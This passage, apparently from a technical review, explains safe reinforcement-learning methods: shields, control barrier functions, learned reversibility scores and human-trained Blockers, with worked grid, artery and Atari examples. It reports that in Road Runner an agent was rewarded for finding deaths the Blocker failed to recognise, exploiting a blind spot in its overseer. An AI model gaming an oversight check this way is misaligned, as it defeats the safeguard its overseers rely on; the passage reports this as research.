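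Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Bernasconi and colleagues that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee both sublinear regret and safety in every episode, even in a problem as simple as a slot machine with several arms. They consider a known safe policy realistic because the agent can often do nothing. Declining to operate served the same purpose for the robot without a mentor. If a safe policy exists but the agent doesn't know it, their agent can find one. It breaks the limit while it searches, but the total violation stays below a fixed amount, however long the run lasts.

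### Shields

A shield is a separate program that blocks dangerous actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute one before training from a precise rule about what must never happen and a simplified model of how the environment can behave. The difficulty is that an action can make a disaster unavoidable long before it happens. In the paper's example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake well before it reaches the edge.

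Suppose a robot moves between neighbouring squares on this grid and must never enter the lava. On ice, it slides one square to the right, whatever it tries to do.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Floor | Ice | Ice | Lava |
| 2 | Floor | Floor | Floor | Goal |

The program works backwards from the lava:

1. It marks D1 as unsafe, because it contains lava.
2. It marks C1, because a robot there always slides into D1.
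3. It marks B1, because a robot there always slides into C1.
4. It stops, because the robot can stay on unmarked squares from any other square.

The shield then blocks every move from an unmarked square to a marked one: A1 to B1, B2 to B1, C2 to C1, and D2 to D1. A robot that starts at A1 can still reach the goal along the bottom row. A rule that only blocked moves straight into the lava would let the robot step onto B1, where it would be too late to avoid the lava.

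With the shield in place, the agent can learn by any method, even exploring at random, without entering the lava. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields enforce the rule during and after training, and that a shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model.

This guarantee depends on a model that includes everything the environment might do. The agent doesn't need to know how likely each outcome is, but it also can't take small risks. Even if the robot slipped on the ice only once in a million steps, the shield would block the same moves. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows some risk in simulated grids with a slippery cliff and lava. A program uses the simulator to generate a model with probabilities, then calculates the lowest possible chance of falling into the lava. The designer chooses how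 strict the threshold is.

A shield gives no guarantee if the real environment does something outside the model. Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shields by solving a game between the agent and the environment. The agent wins if the environment does anything the model rules out, so the calculation doesn't cover what happens afterwards. A designer could have the agent call a mentor when this happens, although by then it might be too late.

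### How the computation grows

The number of situations the program has to check is the number of states in the rule multiplied by the number in the model. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a tank that holds up to 100 litres of water must never overflow or run dry, and its valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The inflow can reach 2 litres a second, so the shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Even this small problem has 602 states.

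If ten such tanks shared a water supply, the program would have to consider them together, and there would be about 6 × 10^27 combinations. The shield therefore avoids computing a posterior, but the number of combinations can still be too large to handle.

Alshiekh and colleagues reply that the model can leave out everything irrelevant to the safety rule. A shield for the tank doesn't need to represent how much energy the heater uses, even though the agent is trying to learn that. This works well for machines with a few clear limits, but for a surgical robot it is much harder to say which details of a patient are irrelevant.

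### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions do a similar job for continuous movement without requiring a list of states. The designer finds a function h that is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The robot may take an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(present state)

where α is between 0 and 1. If h starts out positive, it can then never become negative.

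Suppose h is the distance in millimetres between the robot's instrument and an artery, and α is 0.2. At 10 mm, the instrument may move at most 2 mm closer in one step, and at 8 mm, at most 1.6 mm. It can keep approaching, but ever more slowly, and it never touches the artery. When the robot's controls have a linear effect on its motion, a computer can quickly find the allowed action closest to the one the robot had planned.

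But distance alone doesn't work if the instrument has momentum. Suppose it is moving at 5 mm per step, and each step can be at most 1 mm shorter than the last. Even with maximum braking, it will travel another 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 mm before it stops, so a collision is already unavoidable at a distance of 8 mm. The function h must account for the stopping distance, and the designer must show that every state with a positive h has at least one allowed action. This requires a good model of the motion and becomes difficult when many variables interact.

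An agent can learn a model of its motion from data, but any guarantee then depends on the model's accuracy. *CAPSULE* (2026), a control-theoretic method, trains an ensemble of models with the linear form above before the agent starts learning its task. In a simulated task with a hopping robot, CAPSULE had the fewest safety violations of all the methods compared. A Lagrangian method had the most, but it earned more reward because it ignored the safety limits. These counts come from test episodes after each training update, so they don't include every violation during training.

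Researchers call shields and similar checks safety filters. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) finds that filters greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training on Safety Gymnasium. The filtered agents performed at least as well as those trained with standard constrained methods. Filtering is a big improvement on methods that learn what is dangerous by breaking the safety limit, but it requires a filter that can already identify which actions to block.

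### Learning what can be undone

If nobody can supply a model, the agent might learn from experience which actions it can undo. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* points out that judging this directly takes a working knowledge of physics. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) uses the order of events instead. In recordings of a vase, it is always intact before it is broken, which suggests that breaking it is irreversible. A door can be open and closed in either order, which suggests that opening or closing it can be undone.

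Their method trains a network on pairs of observations from the same run, in random order, to predict which came first. The recordings already contain the right answers, so nobody has to label anything, whereas Xie and colleagues need a human to label some states for their agent. From these predictions, the agent gives each action a in state s a score:

score = average over next states s′ of the probability that s comes after s′ when both occur in a run

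An action that the agent can never undo should score 0, and one that it regularly undoes should score about 0.5. The agent draws an action from its policy, and if the score is below a threshold, it rejects the action and draws again.

Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that the score is at least half the probability that the agent gets back to s under its current policy. If the score is 0.01, for example, that probability is at most 2%. The action may still be possible to undo, because the agent may not try. Ruling out any way back within three steps requires a much lower score. If the agent chooses each of its four actions at least 2.5% of the time, the score must be below about 8 in a million.

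The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an action with a high score is safe. Suppose the surgical robot can always undo one movement, which scores 0.5. A second movement is the same except that it kills the patient 0.2% of the time. Its score is 0.499, so the network would have to be extremely accurate to tell the two apart.

In simple test tasks, Grinsztajn and colleagues obtained policies that never failed, even without access to the reward. They also suggest training the network on existing recordings, so that the agent can avoid irreversible actions from its first step. The recordings then replace the posterior, though they may not include rare accidents. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes the method for comparing only events close together in time, which can miss longer routes back to an earlier state, and for using the same threshold in every situation.

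A more basic problem is that irreversible actions are often useful. A surgical robot that rejected all of them could not remove a tumour. An agent can learn from the order of events whether an action is permanent, but not whether it is a mistake.

### A human who blocks actions

A human who watches the agent can make that judgment. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched every frame while an agent learned to play Atari games. If the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over permanently.

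Saunders and colleagues chose one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. A person watched for about four and a half hours per game. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

In Pong, the block was also lifted after the human phase in one test, and the agent was only penalized for catastrophes, but it never stopped causing them. After avoiding them for a while, it forgot how bad they were and had to cause another to relearn this. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 30%. An agent that has learned to avoid a mistake may therefore still need the restriction.

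The Blocker failed in Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe. Dying at the right moment lets the agent repeat part of that level and earn more points, so the agent was rewarded for finding deaths that the Blocker didn't recognize. After 16 million frames, it found one by running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for its pursuer to kill it. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, which reduced the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. That is a fiftieth of the rate without oversight, but it still means about 100 deaths in a million frames.

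A person could prevent all of these catastrophes at the last moment. The surgeon could also prevent one if the robot were about to cut an artery, but not if its crucial error had come ten minutes earlier.

The human time required is

time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per example × 120 examples, or a little over four hours. The total was low because the untrained agent kept attempting the catastrophe. A safer agent makes a Blocker harder to train. Once the agent had learned to avoid the catastrophe, it made only about one attempt per 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would take about 110 days of continuous watching.

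Saunders and colleagues suggest that the human could take breaks and return when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar region. They warn that the agent's rule for deciding when to call the human must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), systems that combine reinforcement learning with human intervention still generally rely on the operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and make the correction. Its method trains a second agent to do all three, with a human as backup. The second agent has to recognize danger by itself, which the Blocker failed to do in Road Runner.
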